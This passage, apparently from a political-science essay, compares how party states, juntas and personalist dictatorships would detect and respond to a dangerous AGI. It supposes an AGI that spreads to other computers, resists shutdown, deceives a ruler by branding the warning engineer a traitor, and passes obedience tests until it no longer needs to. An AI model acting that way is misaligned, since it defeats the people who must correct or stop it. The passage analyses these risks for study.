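| Single-party | The laboratory, its ministry or a party inspector | The politburo, or a leader strong enough to act alone | A ruined career, expulsion or a corruption inquiry |
| Junta | Technical officers in any service with access | The junta, or the commander who guards the data centre | Lost promotion, or a quarrel between the services |
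| Personalist | An engineer or relative whom the ruler trusts | The ruler | Dismissal, prison or death |

In a party state, many people could raise the alarm, but each could also leave it to someone else. A minister who had promised the politburo a working AGI could not raise it without admitting that he was wrong. He would find it easier to propose another round of tests than a shutdown, because he could do so without accusing anybody. But if the AGI were spreading to other computers, it might be too late to stop it by the time the politburo met.

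A junta might act faster once it knew of the danger, because the officer guarding the data centre could cut the power. The navy's engineers would also have a motive to find faults in an AGI that the army controlled, but the army might dismiss any faults they reported as an attempt to weaken a rival. Each service would hesitate to switch off its own AGI while the others kept theirs.

A lone ruler could order a shutdown in minutes without consulting anyone, and a single trusted person might be enough to convince him. This speed could matter a great deal in an emergency, but he would have difficulty hearing about the danger in time. An engineer who told him to switch off the system that protected him from coups would sound much like someone planning a coup. If the AGI had learned to avoid being switched off, it could make this worse by telling the ruler that the engineer was a traitor. It would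 have to deceive only one man, whereas in a politburo or a junta it might have to deceive several people who could compare what it had told them.

A personalist regime therefore seems the most likely to miss a warning about its AGI, though the evidence is indirect. A party state seems more likely to record the warning but fail to act on it. The evidence on juntas is too thin to say whether rivalry between the services would expose faults more often than it hid them. A party leader who had purged his colleagues might have the weaknesses of both systems, because he would have many layers of officials below him and no colleagues who dared to object.

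### Might a suspicious ruler be careful?

A ruler who won't trust his own defence minister may well refuse to trust a machine more capable than any minister. Gehlbach's theory concerns human deputies, but its logic supports this, because an AGI would resemble an extremely able deputy who might be capable of taking power. A ruler who saw it that way might do without an AGI, as Idi Amin did without a deputy, or choose a weaker model that he felt sure he could control. He might also keep the system away from weapons and communications.

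The precautions that protect a ruler from other people could make it harder to detect a fault in the AGI. To stop his rivals from using the AGI, he would let fewer people see the logs and put a loyalist in charge. He would also suspect outside experts of spying, though they might have found the fault. He might test the AGI for obedience, as he would test an official, and a deceptive system could pass by obeying until it no longer needed to.

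His caution would also depend on how secure he felt. Suppose an AGI would cut a ruler's risk of losing office over the next five years by three-quarters, but had a 20 per cent chance of escaping his control, which he considers as bad as losing office. He would gain by using it only if his five-year risk without it was above 25 per cent. At the rates of removal given earlier, a junta leader with an 18 per cent yearly risk has a 63 per cent risk over five years, so he would use it. A monarch with a 5 per cent yearly risk has a 23 per cent risk over five years, so he would wait.

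Under these invented figures for the AGI, the leaders whose colleagues can most easily remove them have the strongest motive to take a chance on it. Their colleagues might stop them if they found out in time. A secure lone ruler would have less reason to hurry, but he could lose that security as quickly as Bashar al-Assad did.
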